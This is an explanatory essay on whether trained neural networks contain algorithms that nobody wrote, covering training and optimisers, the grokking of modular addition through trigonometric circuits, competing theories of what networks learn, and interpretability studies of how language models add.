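# Learned and hand-specified algorithms in neural networks, and whether it matters that we do not know how they work

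## What do people write, and what does training write?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through many multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters, and a network may have from a handful to more than a trillion of them. Programmers decide how to lay out the arithmetic, but they don't choose each weight the way they decide each step of ordinary software. Instead, an automatic process called training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Most of what the network can do depends on these weights.

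An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns inputs into outputs. A hand-specified algorithm is one whose steps a person chose and wrote down. A learned algorithm is one that a network's trained weights carry out and whose steps no person chose. Whether trained networks contain anything that deserves to be called a learned algorithm is an empirical question.

### What people supply

People provide four things before training starts:

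- the architecture, which is the fixed layout of the network: its layers, their sizes and the operations that connect them
- the training objective, a formula that scores how wrong the outputs are
- the data
- the optimiser, the rule that changes the weights during training so as to reduce the error

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a large current example in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The larger of its two language models has 1.6 trillion weights, about 49 billion of which are used to process any one token (a word or a piece of one). Its engineers trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The usual objective for this kind of model is next-token prediction. In *Navigating LLM Valley*, Ranganath (2026) writes this objective as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, summed over the text. The penalty for a token is 0.69 if the model gave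 it a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if the model gave it 0.01. People also write the other objectives used in later phases of training, such as rewards for solving a problem.

Engineers can specify parts of training very exactly. DeepSeek's optimiser repeats one matrix operation ten times per step, and the engineers fixed its coefficients for the first eight repeats at 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315. They did not choose the model's 1.6 trillion weights this way. Training set them, and reading them at one per second would take a person about fifty thousand years.

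Many layers of the network consist of "experts", smaller sub-networks of which only a few run for each token. In the first several blocks of layers, a fixed formula that the engineers wrote picks the experts from the token's identity number. In the later blocks, scores that depend on learned weights pick them. Anyone can use the formula to work out which expert a given token will go to, but somebody has to investigate the trained network to find out what the learned scores respond to.

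### One step of training

Almost all training rests on gradient descent. Write θ for the whole list of weights and L for the loss, the number that the objective assigns to the network's errors. The gradient ∇L states, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The update rule is

θ ← θ − η∇L

The update replaces each weight with its old value minus its gradient times a small number η, the learning rate, which people choose. Subtracting moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

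Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts ŷ = w·x, and its only training example has input 2 and correct output 6. The loss is the squared error, (w·x − y)², and w starts at 1. The prediction is 2, the error is −4 and the loss is 16. The gradient is 2x(w·x − y) = 2 × 2 × (−4) = −16. With a learning rate of η = 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The prediction rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. A second step gives w = 2.28, and after ten steps w is about 2.99, close to the correct value of 3. With η = 0.3, the first step would have overshot to w = 5.8 and increased the loss.

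Training set the weight to 3, but a programmer chose to multiply the input by a weight, and that choice affects what the model predicts. If the programmer had written w·x² instead, the same example would have led to w = 1.5. Both models output 6 for an input of 2. For an input of 3, which neither was trained on, the first predicts 9 and the second 13.5, and the training example can't show which is right.

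Real training sets are too large for the program to compute the full gradient at every step, so it averages the gradients of a small random batch of examples instead. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Writers often use "SGD" for the whole family of methods that grew out of it, which can mislead because large models are usually trained with something other than SGD itself. Adam-style optimisers are the most common choice for language models, according to *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026).

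Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (v). At each step it subtracts η·m/√v from the weight, with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. In the one-weight example, after the standard correction for the averages starting at zero, the first step has m = −16 and √v = 16. The ratio is −1, so the weight increases by η, from 1 to 1.05. Plain gradient descent moved it to 1.8. AdamW, the usual variant, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

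The claim that the optimiser is usually Adam is less safe than it was. Ranganath still calls AdamW dominant, but *DeepSeek-V4* used Muon for most of the network. Muon treats each weight matrix as one object and evens out the update across the matrix's directions. AdamW was kept for a few components, including the input embedding and the normalisation weights. In a later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), AdamW handles only the normalisation weights and other parameters that do not form matrices. Khona and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA found that Muon and another matrix method, SOAP, beat AdamW at every scale they tested, up to models of 72 billion parameters. All these methods start from the gradient but use it differently, so two optimisers that begin from the same weights can finish at different ones. This is why researchers study an optimiser's implicit bias, which is its own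 influence on the solution that training reaches.

### A function, an algorithm and whatever runs it

Suppose the task is to put the list 7, 2, 5 in ascending order. One method compares neighbouring numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. It swaps 7 and 2 to get 2, 7, 5, then swaps 7 and 5 to get 2, 5, 7, and stops when a full pass needs no swap. Another method places each number without swapping, by counting how many others are smaller. Two are smaller than 7, so 7 goes third. None is smaller than 2, so 2 goes first. One is smaller than 5, so 5 goes second.

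The function pairs each list with its sorted version, and the two methods are different algorithms for computing it. A laptop or a person with a pencil could run either one. Knowing the function or the laptop's circuits is not enough to identify the algorithm.

Both methods sort lists without repeats correctly, so a tester who tried only those would miss that the methods can differ on a list such as 5, 5, 2. Swapping still sorts it correctly. Counting finds one smaller number for each 5, so it puts both in second place and leaves third place empty, unless somebody has added a rule for ties.

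The numbers in a network can specify a procedure. For example, a unit might add two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and output 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, it checks whether both inputs are 1. Lowering the threshold to 0.5, without changing the layout, makes it check whether at least one input is 1. Engineers can wire such units together into any logical circuit, so the weights in a large network can determine a long sequence of operations that appears nowhere in the code.

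The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a similar separation in the early 1980s between what a system computes, the steps and representations it uses to do so, and the physical machinery underneath. His distinction helps with the dispute over whether anybody knows how neural networks work. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) object to the claim that nobody does. They argue that people designed and built the networks, and so know their structure, their purpose and the function they are meant to approximate. This is correct, and it is a fair criticism of talk about unfathomable machine minds, but it covers only Marr's top and bottom levels. A person would need to know the steps in between to foresee the failure on 5, 5, 2.

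Guest and colleagues also point out that experts understand pendulums and databases even though these behave in ways experts cannot predict. This seems right, and it means that being surprised by a system doesn't by itself show that we don't understand it. Mechanistic understanding here means knowing which internal steps produce a network's outputs, well enough to predict or change its behaviour. It comes in degrees and doesn't require predicting every output. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers can measure and manipulate everything inside a language model, which no one can do with a brain, but that mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, still lacks an agreed framework.

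### An edge filter somebody wrote, and some that nobody wrote

Image processing offers a case where the hand-specified and the learned version of a step can sit next to each other. In 1968 Irwin Sobel and Gary Feldman presented a small filter that finds edges. For vertical edges it consists of nine numbers:

```
-1   0  +1
-2   0  +2
-1   0  +1
```

A program lays the filter over a 3×3 patch of pixels, multiplies each pixel's brightness by the number on top of it, and adds up the results. It then slides the filter along and repeats. If a patch is dark on the left and bright on the right, with brightnesses of 10, 10 and 90 in every row, the top and bottom rows each contribute 80 and the middle row 160, for a total of 320. A patch of uniform brightness gives 0. A horizontal edge also gives 0, so the programmer turns the filter on its side to detect horizontal edges.

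Each of the nine numbers has a reason. The left column is negative and the right column positive because an edge is a difference between the two sides. The middle row counts double to give more influence to the pixels nearest the centre. The numbers sum to zero so that uniform brightness has no effect.

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained an image classifier that led much of the field to take up deep learning. Its first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11×11 pixels in three colours, so each filter has 363 numbers and the layer has almost 35,000. The researchers specified that the network slides each filter across the image, multiplies its numbers by the pixel values and adds the results. Training set the filters' numbers, and its objective concerned only the correct label for each photograph. When the researchers plotted the trained filters as small pictures,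 many showed light and dark stripes at various angles, and others showed blobs of colour. The striped filters respond to edges and fine repeating patterns.

So training produced filters close to Sobel and Feldman's idea, though nobody specified edges. The learned filters are messier, and no comment in the code explains the 200th number in a given filter. There may be no separate reason for that number. The first layer is also the easiest to understand, because its filters act directly on pixels and a plot shows what they match. Later filters act on the outputs of earlier ones, so a plot of their weights is hard to interpret. A filter that looks like an edge detector probably detects edges, but the plot doesn't show what the rest of the network does with its output.

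### Short code, long result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Those lines specify an architecture, a loss and an optimiser such as SGD or Adam, and a student can learn to follow all of it. After training, the network's knowledge of what objects look like is stored in millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that such a network is far easier to understand through the code that makes it than through the properties of the trained network, such as which inputs a unit responds to or how strongly two units connect. They aimed this argument at neuroscientists, who might do well to study the rules of development and learning. If brains are similar, those rules may be much simpler than the adult brain they produce.

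The figure of 100 lines leaves out the software libraries that such a program calls, which are many times longer, but people wrote those too. The code, the data and the random starting values together determine the trained model, so in principle a short program plus a dataset is a complete description of it. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their software so that a repeated run can reproduce the same numbers bit for bit. But a repeated run only produces a second copy of the weights, which explains no more than the first. Gyges points out in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that no way of reading the training code will reveal what poem the finished model writes on request. People have to reverse-engineer a thing they made themselves, which is part of what is meant by the common remark that engineers grow AI systems rather than build them.

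It is unclear whether this difficulty is permanent. Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. A child can memorise the few rules needed to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but nobody has a comparably short account of how to play Go well, and a network that does so may have no short summary either. Lillicrap and Kording allow that understanding may still come. Gyges is more pessimistic, and expects that for some highly optimised systems the only correct explanation will be as large as the system itself. Neither view has been proven, and the answer may well differ between learned steps, since the edge filters turned out to be readable.

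If no person chose the steps a trained network carries out, what determined them? Companies keep improving networks by making them larger. Is this like running the same program on a faster computer, or does the larger network run a different program? Does it matter if people cannot say what the steps are, as long as the outputs are good?

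## Do trained networks contain algorithms that nobody wrote?

At least some trained networks contain algorithms that nobody wrote. The clearest case is a small network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained to add two numbers modulo 113 and then analyzed in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Adding modulo 113 means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. A programmer would write one line of code that adds the numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more. The network computes the same function with sines and cosines, a method that nobody on the team had asked for or expected.

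### The set-up and the late jump

The network is a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with one layer and about 226,000 weights. Its input is three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. Each number is represented by an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input indicates that 6 comes after 5 or that the labels stand for quantities.

An embedding table first replaces each label with a list of 128 numbers learned during training. Four attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, then gather information about a and b at the equals sign. A block of 512 simple units (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) transforms the result. The output weights convert the units' outputs into 113 scores, one for each possible answer, and the network gives the answer with the highest score.

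There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800, and kept the rest for testing. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 for 40,000 steps, each on all the training pairs at once. They set the weight decay, which controls how strongly AdamW shrinks the weights, to 1. A weight then stays large only if the gradient keeps pushing it back up.

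The network soon memorised the training pairs, getting every one right, but still failed on the test pairs. After roughly 10,000 steps, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers use the term "grokking" for this late jump from memorising to generalising (giving correct answers for inputs that were not in the training data). A team at OpenAI led by Alethea Power first reported it in 2022. It was puzzling because the network had fitted the training pairs long before and had received no new data.

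### Adding by rotation

The method that Nanda and colleagues found in the weights treats numbers as positions on a circle. Let p be the modulus, and let w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers 0 to p − 1 sit in order around the circle. With k = 14, going from one number to the next moves 14 places round instead of one. The network does the following:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of its point on the circle, and does the same for b.
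2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two points into one whose angle is the sum of their angles. They use the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights score each candidate answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. The output weights also add up these scores over several frequencies k.

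Step 2 is the difficult one for a network because it requires multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, which a weighted sum can't do. Step 3 is easier because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each candidate, so the network can store them as weights.

Take p = 7, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 6. Each place on the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 3 sits at 154.3 degrees and has coordinates −0.90 and 0.43. The number 6 sits at 308.6 degrees, with coordinates 0.62 and −0.78. The identities in step 2 give −0.22 and 0.97, which is the point at 102.9 degrees. The two angles actually add up to 462.9 degrees, but that is one full turn plus 102.9, so going round the circle takes care of the remainder. The point at 102.9 degrees belongs to the number 2, and 3 + 6 = 9 does leave a remainder of 2. The scores are:

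| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

One frequency separates the right answer from its neighbours by a comfortable margin when there are seven numbers, but not when there are 113. At frequency 14, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998 against 1 for the correct answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 places is almost exactly one turn. Choosing another frequency changes which wrong candidates score this high but doesn't lower their scores, since 113 is prime and every frequency produces the same 113 scores in a different order.

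Adding the scores from several frequencies solves this problem, because each frequency has different near misses. The candidate that is off by 8 scores −0.990 at frequency 35, which cancels nearly all of its score at frequency 14. A candidate that is off by 16 scores high at both frequencies (0.994 at 14 and 0.961 at 35) but about −0.65 at frequency 52. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5, the candidate off by 8 about 1.4 and the candidate off by 16 about 2.6.

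McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the number of frequencies needed for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so a few are enough even for much larger moduli. The networks they trained followed that pattern. Single-frequency solutions also appeared, but rarely, at the edge of the range of training settings.

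### How anyone can tell

Different algorithms can produce the same correct answers, as the two sorting methods do, so identifying which one a network uses requires evidence from inside the network.

Nanda and colleagues began by applying a discrete Fourier transform to the embedding table. The transform splits any list of 113 values into a constant and waves of 56 different frequencies, much as a sound can be split into pitches. A table without wave structure would have components spread over all 56 frequencies. This table had sizable components at only six, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of them.

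The output weights matched the account even more closely. Ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced them with an error of under 0.55% of their size. The quantities that step 2 predicts, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in each of the values these weights extract from the MLP.

They then tested whether the formula could replace the network's scores. The network produces 113 scores for each of 12,769 pairs, or more than 1.4 million numbers. A sum of five cosines with five fitted coefficients explained 95% of their variation. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's also lowered the test loss, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so most of the unexplained 5% was probably noise that made the network's predictions slightly worse.

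The most persuasive tests are ablations, in which researchers delete part of a network and measure the effect on its performance. They can show that a network relies on the waves found in its weights, which finding the waves doesn't prove. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten sine and cosine directions from the MLP's output, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers. When they kept those ten directions and removed everything else, the loss fell to half its original value. It is hard to see how a network using some other method could behave like this.

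The account establishes that the MLP outputs the right quantities, but not how its units compute them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that the original analysis left this block as a black box. Of the 512 units, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, but the formula describes their behaviour without deriving it from the weights. In a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, his first write-up of the work, Nanda concedes that some details of even this model remained unclear.

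*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the missing step in a simpler architecture, two-layer networks without attention trained to add modulo 23. Each unit adds its inputs and then applies a ReLU, a fixed function that turns negative totals into zero. A function of this kind can stand in for multiplication. Squaring a sum, for instance, gives (u + v)² = u² + 2uv + v², which contains the product of u and v. When the researchers replaced the ReLU after training with x² or the absolute value of x, the network still answered everything correctly, but with x or x³ its accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance. The functions that worked all have a part that is the same for x and −x, as ReLU does. Each unit also produces many unwanted terms, which largely cancel when the network adds up the outputs of many units.

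### What happened before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they looked for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training, using two measurements. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the scores, and it falls as the trigonometric method becomes good enough to work alone. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the five frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

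For the first 1,400 steps, the network memorised the training data. The excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the five frequencies were contributing nothing.

Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss both stayed flat, but the excluded loss was rising and the restricted loss had started to fall. The network was gradually shifting from its memorised answers to the trigonometric method. The researchers call this phase circuit formation. A circuit is a group of connected units in a network that together carry out an identifiable step of computation.

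The test score jumped in the third phase, cleanup, which ran from about step 9,400 to step 14,000. The total size of the weights dropped sharply as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution, which had been adding noise to the answers for unseen pairs. The score therefore changed suddenly, although the algorithm behind it had been forming for thousands of steps.

This improves on watching accuracy alone, but the researchers had to know which five frequencies the finished network used before they could track them. They say they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

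Nanda suggests, though he calls the idea speculative, that the network memorised first because each part of the trigonometric method is of little use until the others exist. A good embedding doesn't reduce the error if nothing multiplies the sines and cosines afterwards, so the early gradients towards each part are weak. Memorising doesn't depend on several parts developing together. Once the network has memorised the pairs, weight decay still pushes it towards solutions that fit them with smaller weights, including the trigonometric method.

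The networks that He and colleagues trained also went through three stages, but their weights kept growing during the first period of generalisation, whereas the weights in Nanda's run had been shrinking since memorisation ended. Weight decay became dominant only around step 10,000, in a slow final stage. During memorisation, the network also got a test pair right if it had seen the same two numbers in the opposite order, so it was doing more than storing individual answers. It seems fairly safe to say that an algorithm forms while the network still relies on memorised answers, but I would not expect the exact stages to be the same in other set-ups.

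### What people chose and what they didn't

People chose the task, the modulus, the transformer, the share of pairs to train on and the weight decay. The objective rewarded correct answers and had no term for circles or frequencies. Mathematicians have known the trigonometric identities for centuries, but nobody put them into this network, so its algorithm counts as learned.

A person can decide whether the algorithm appears by changing one training setting, without knowing what the algorithm is. When Nanda and colleagues set the weight decay to zero, the network never generalised, and the excluded loss showed no sign of the trigonometric circuit forming. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also led to grokking in some runs, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not.

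The amount of data had a similar effect. With 10% or 20% of the pairs, the network had not generalised after 40,000 steps. With 30% to 50% it grokked, and with 60% or more it generalised right away. The proposed explanation is that memorising needs more weight for every additional pair, while the trigonometric method needs the same amount however many pairs there are, so beyond some point the trigonometric method needs less.

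Results for other moduli partly support this explanation. Networks trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 53, only about 840 pairs, never generalised with a weight decay of 1 but did with 5. Networks trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 401, about 48,000 pairs, generalised immediately. However, the number of examples can't be the only factor, because networks trained on 10% of the pairs modulo 401 never generalised, even though that was about 16,000 pairs, four times as many as the original network had.

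Chance also affected which frequencies a network used. Nanda and colleagues repeated the main experiment from four other random starting points, and all four networks learned the trigonometric method with three or four frequencies. But one used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Another group, He and colleagues, traced a similar effect in their two-layer networks to the random starting weights, which give each unit a little of every frequency. The frequency that starts out largest, and whose waves in the unit's input and output weights are best aligned, grows fastest and comes to dominate the unit. They proved this for a simplified version of the network with small starting weights.

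It is less clear why training produces waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that just because a network can represent modular addition with waves doesn't mean that training must find them, and that earlier work had not fully explained why it does. Its approach is to derive the waves from statistics of the training data.

### From one network to others

One network is enough to refute the claim that training can only produce a store of remembered examples, but it does not show how common learned algorithms are. The result might also have depended on something peculiar to transformers, though later studies have made this much less likely.

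*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025) trained a recurrent network on the same task, also using 30% of the pairs modulo 113. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries a running state forward instead of using attention. The network learned to use six frequencies, and its final state contained cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) with errors of 0.3% to 1.7%.

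Deleting any one frequency from the output weights left accuracy at 99.4% or higher, so the network had some redundancy. When the frequencies were deleted one after another, accuracy was still 100% after two deletions, then fell to 87.3%, 28.3% and 6.2% with the next three. Deleting all six reduced it to 0.885%, the 1-in-113 rate of guessing. Rangamani found the same structure when he repeated the training with up to 70% of the pairs, and those networks used between six and eight frequencies.

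McCracken and colleagues found wave patterns in networks with one to four layers and for many moduli, including non-prime ones. Researchers still disagree about whether these networks learn one algorithm or several, but either way nobody wrote the methods they use.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a network that grokked modular multiplication turns it into addition using discrete logarithms. Modular multiplication had seemed to be a counterexample because the usual analysis found a jumble of all frequencies and no readable method. According to the paper, the jumble came from using a tool suited to addition, and a transform suited to multiplication revealed the network's method as a sparse pattern.

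The trick works modulo 7, for example, because every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder of a power of 3. Dividing 3² = 9 by 7 leaves 2, and dividing 3³ = 27 by 7 leaves 6. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding the exponents to get 3⁵ = 243, which leaves a remainder of 5, as does the direct product, 12. The network can therefore reuse the method of adding on a circle, with the exponents in place of the numbers. Someone who had used only the first tool could reasonably have concluded that there was no neat algorithm.

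Interpretations of trained networks can also be wrong. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended Nanda's account of modular addition to other operations, including the composition of permutations (ways of reordering a list). McCracken and colleagues report that a later team examined permutation networks trained under identical conditions and found a different mechanism. The account of modular addition is better supported, because several groups have tested it by deleting and replacing parts of the network.

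All of these networks are tiny by current standards, and each has a single task whose exact mathematical structure the researchers already knew, which helped them recognise what they found. Nanda and colleagues still needed a lot of manual work, and they warned that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder problems. A language model handles grammar, facts and arithmetic with the same weights, and there may be no compact rule to learn for much of what it does. Its good answers might come from algorithms like this one, from memorised examples, or from rough rules that usually work.

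## How often is what is learned an algorithm and not a set of shortcuts?

Nobody can give a figure, because researchers have worked out the inner steps of only a few networks in detail. The small network that adds modulo 113 uses one method for every pair of numbers. Language models that add ordinary numbers seem to combine many partial rules, although some fit together systematically. Training usually fails to find some very short algorithms.

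A shortcut is an unintended rule that works on the training data and similar inputs but fails elsewhere. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a network can label cows correctly by checking for grass, but it will then miss a cow on a beach. Checking for grass is also an algorithm in the broad sense, because it takes steps. The distinction here is whether a network's steps give the intended answer in general or only on familiar inputs.

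### Learning as a search for programs

The most ambitious view is that successful networks nearly always learn algorithms. Its defenders, who set it out at length in early 2026, call it program synthesis. They propose that training in effect searches possible programs for a simple one that explains the data.

A program here means a solution made by connecting simple pieces. Each piece takes only a few inputs, so the solution has to compute intermediate results. A table with four rows describes a piece that takes two inputs of 0 or 1, but a piece with twenty such inputs would need 1,048,576 rows. Without a limit on inputs, a single piece could take the whole input and store every answer.

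People build every network out of small operations, but the thesis is about what training adds. Its defenders compare the layout to a programmable chip, a blank grid of components that an engineer configures into a particular circuit, and the weights to the configuration.

Some of the evidence comes from studying the units inside networks. In the image classifier InceptionV1, researchers traced a car detector back to units that respond to wheels, windows and car bodies, and found that many object detectors share the same edge detectors. Those who argue that networks learn algorithms admit that results this clean are rare, so they also rely on a mathematical argument.

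Suppose a method has to approximate any smooth function of d inputs to within an error ε. A classical theorem shows that the number of adjustable values it needs grows at least as fast as

ε^(−d/r)

where r measures how smooth the functions are. With ε = 0.1 and r = 1, this is 100 values for two inputs and 10 billion for ten. For an image with a million pixels it is a 1 followed by a million zeros. Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. Networks with millions of weights classify such images well, so the functions they learn can't be arbitrary smooth functions.

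Composition would explain how networks avoid the curse of dimensionality. If two-input pieces combine the million pixels in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one result is left, the whole calculation needs 999,999 pieces. At 100 values per piece, that is about 100 million values. The number actually needed is higher, because errors in early pieces carry over into later ones, but it is still far smaller than the earlier number.

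This argument shows that real tasks have some special structure, but not that the structure is compositional. Defenders of the compositional view cite theorems about functions that a deep network can compute with a modest number of weights, while a shallow network needs exponentially many. A person would typically calculate these functions step by step. However, many of them are artificial, and the theorems establish what a network can represent, not what training will find.

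A critic trained in program synthesis objected to the thesis's use of that term, which already names a research field where people write software that searches a restricted space of programs for one that meets a specification. The thesis contrasted its idea with restricted searches and with trying programs one by one, but both methods are standard in program synthesis. The defence was that gradient descent seems closer to constructing a program than to going through a list. The critic found the thesis clearer after replacing the term with "Solomonoff induction", an ideal method from the 1960s that no computer can carry out exactly, which considers every program consistent with the data and gives shorter ones more weight.

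Once the wording was settled, the critic asked what else anyone thought networks were doing, since any efficient solution computes intermediate results and reuses them. The critic expected networks to resemble living things or programs produced by simulated evolution, which have recognisable parts but also many odd dependencies between them. They are fairly simple, but not as simple as possible. This claim is weaker than the thesis and fits the evidence below better.

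The defenders also acknowledge that someone could gradually change a network's weights from ones that carry out one program to ones that carry out another, with no obvious point where the program changes. Until somebody defines what a program in a network is, it will be hard to say what would count as a network without one.

Most networks also look messy inside. Defenders of the thesis reply that researchers may be looking at the wrong level. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip that ran early video games. They found transistors whose removal stopped a particular game, but this didn't explain how the chip ran its programs. Similarly, the modular multiplication network looked like a jumble until someone used the right transform. The reply is fair, but it makes the thesis harder to test. If neat internals count as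 evidence for the thesis and messy ones don't count against it, its supporters also need to make predictions about behaviour.

### Learning as interpolation

A group of neuroscientists has defended nearly the opposite view, called direct fit. They argue that large networks fit a very flexible curve to a huge number of examples and answer a new question by placing it among similar examples, without needing to learn the rule that produced them.

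The neuroscientists illustrated this with a network of 180,600 weights, which they trained on 10,000 points from a sine wave, all with x between −5 and 5. The network predicted new points within that range about as well as the sine formula, but its predictions outside the range were poor. They also trained a recurrent network to continue waves of 2.5 to 4.5 cycles per second, leaving out exactly 3 and 4. It could continue waves of 3 and 4 cycles per second, but not of 1, 2, 5 or 6.

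They argue that with enough data this weakness seldom matters, because nearly every new input will lie between training examples. They compare training to evolution, which fits organisms to their surroundings without any model of them.

Covering many dimensions densely takes an enormous amount of data, because ten values for each of d inputs make 10^d combinations. The curse of dimensionality is therefore a problem for this view too. Its defenders can answer that real images and sentences occupy a small and fairly smooth part of the space of possible inputs, which is probably true. The modular addition network is harder for them to explain because its inputs are arbitrary labels, and nothing lies between the labels for 5 and 7 until the network has arranged them on circles.

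A network that has learned a general algorithm should keep working beyond the range of its training data, while one that only interpolates should fail there. The network with the general algorithm should also use the same internal steps for all inputs, while the parts of an interpolating network may each handle a limited group of inputs.

### How language models add

Arithmetic is a convenient test because people know several exact algorithms for it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the language models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They gave the models short addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, such as "226 − 68 =", using only numbers that the model reads as a single token.

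They used activation patching to find which parts of the network affect the answer. They ran the model on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved its internal values. They then ran it on the original problem, swapped in the saved values for one part of the network at a time, and measured how much the answer changed. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, a few attention heads carried information about the numbers to the final position, where MLP blocks in the second half of the network produced the answer. When they replaced the values everywhere else with averages, this circuit kept 96% of the model's performance by their measure.

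About 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the MLP blocks to give correct answers. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each of these units became active. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as the first number being even. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important units to simple patterns like these, which the researchers call heuristics.

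Rules this crude can still produce an exact answer. For 226 − 68, suppose one unit favours results from 150 to 180 and another favours numbers ending in 8. Both favour 158, 168 and 178. If a third unit favours results from 140 to 165, only 158 gets support from all three. The first unit comes from the study, and the other two are made up for illustration. In the model, many such units each add a little to the scores of the numbers they favour, and the number with the highest total becomes the answer.

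When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the units for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. Problems the model got wrong had more matching units on average than problems it got right, so its mistakes didn't come from a lack of heuristics. On the problems it got wrong, the units gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. The researchers concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a general algorithm nor a store of memorised sums.

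Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports that the models it tested represent a number by its position on a straight line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The researchers call this shape a helix. In the sum 81 + 57, adding 1 and 7 on the circle of period 10 gives 8, the last digit. The circle of period 100 gives 38. The numbers 38 and 138 have the same position on all four circles but different positions on the line. The method resembles the rotations in the modular addition network.

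Kantamneni and Tegmark checked that the models use the helix. They changed the first number in a sum, ran GPT-J on the new sum, and replaced its internal values for that number with values calculated from the helix formula for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by an average of 7.21 at the best layer. The increase was 8.34 using the model's real values for the original number, 6.13 using a standard statistical summary with the same number of components as the helix, and 3.09 using a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

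They also traced the order of the steps in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the final position. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. However, the researchers couldn't isolate how the MLP blocks combine the two helices into one.

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A unit that responds to even numbers follows a wave of period 2, and a unit that responds to a last digit follows waves of period 10 or less. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's important units follow waves with the four periods of the helix. The same unit can therefore be described as a heuristic or as part of the trigonometric method.

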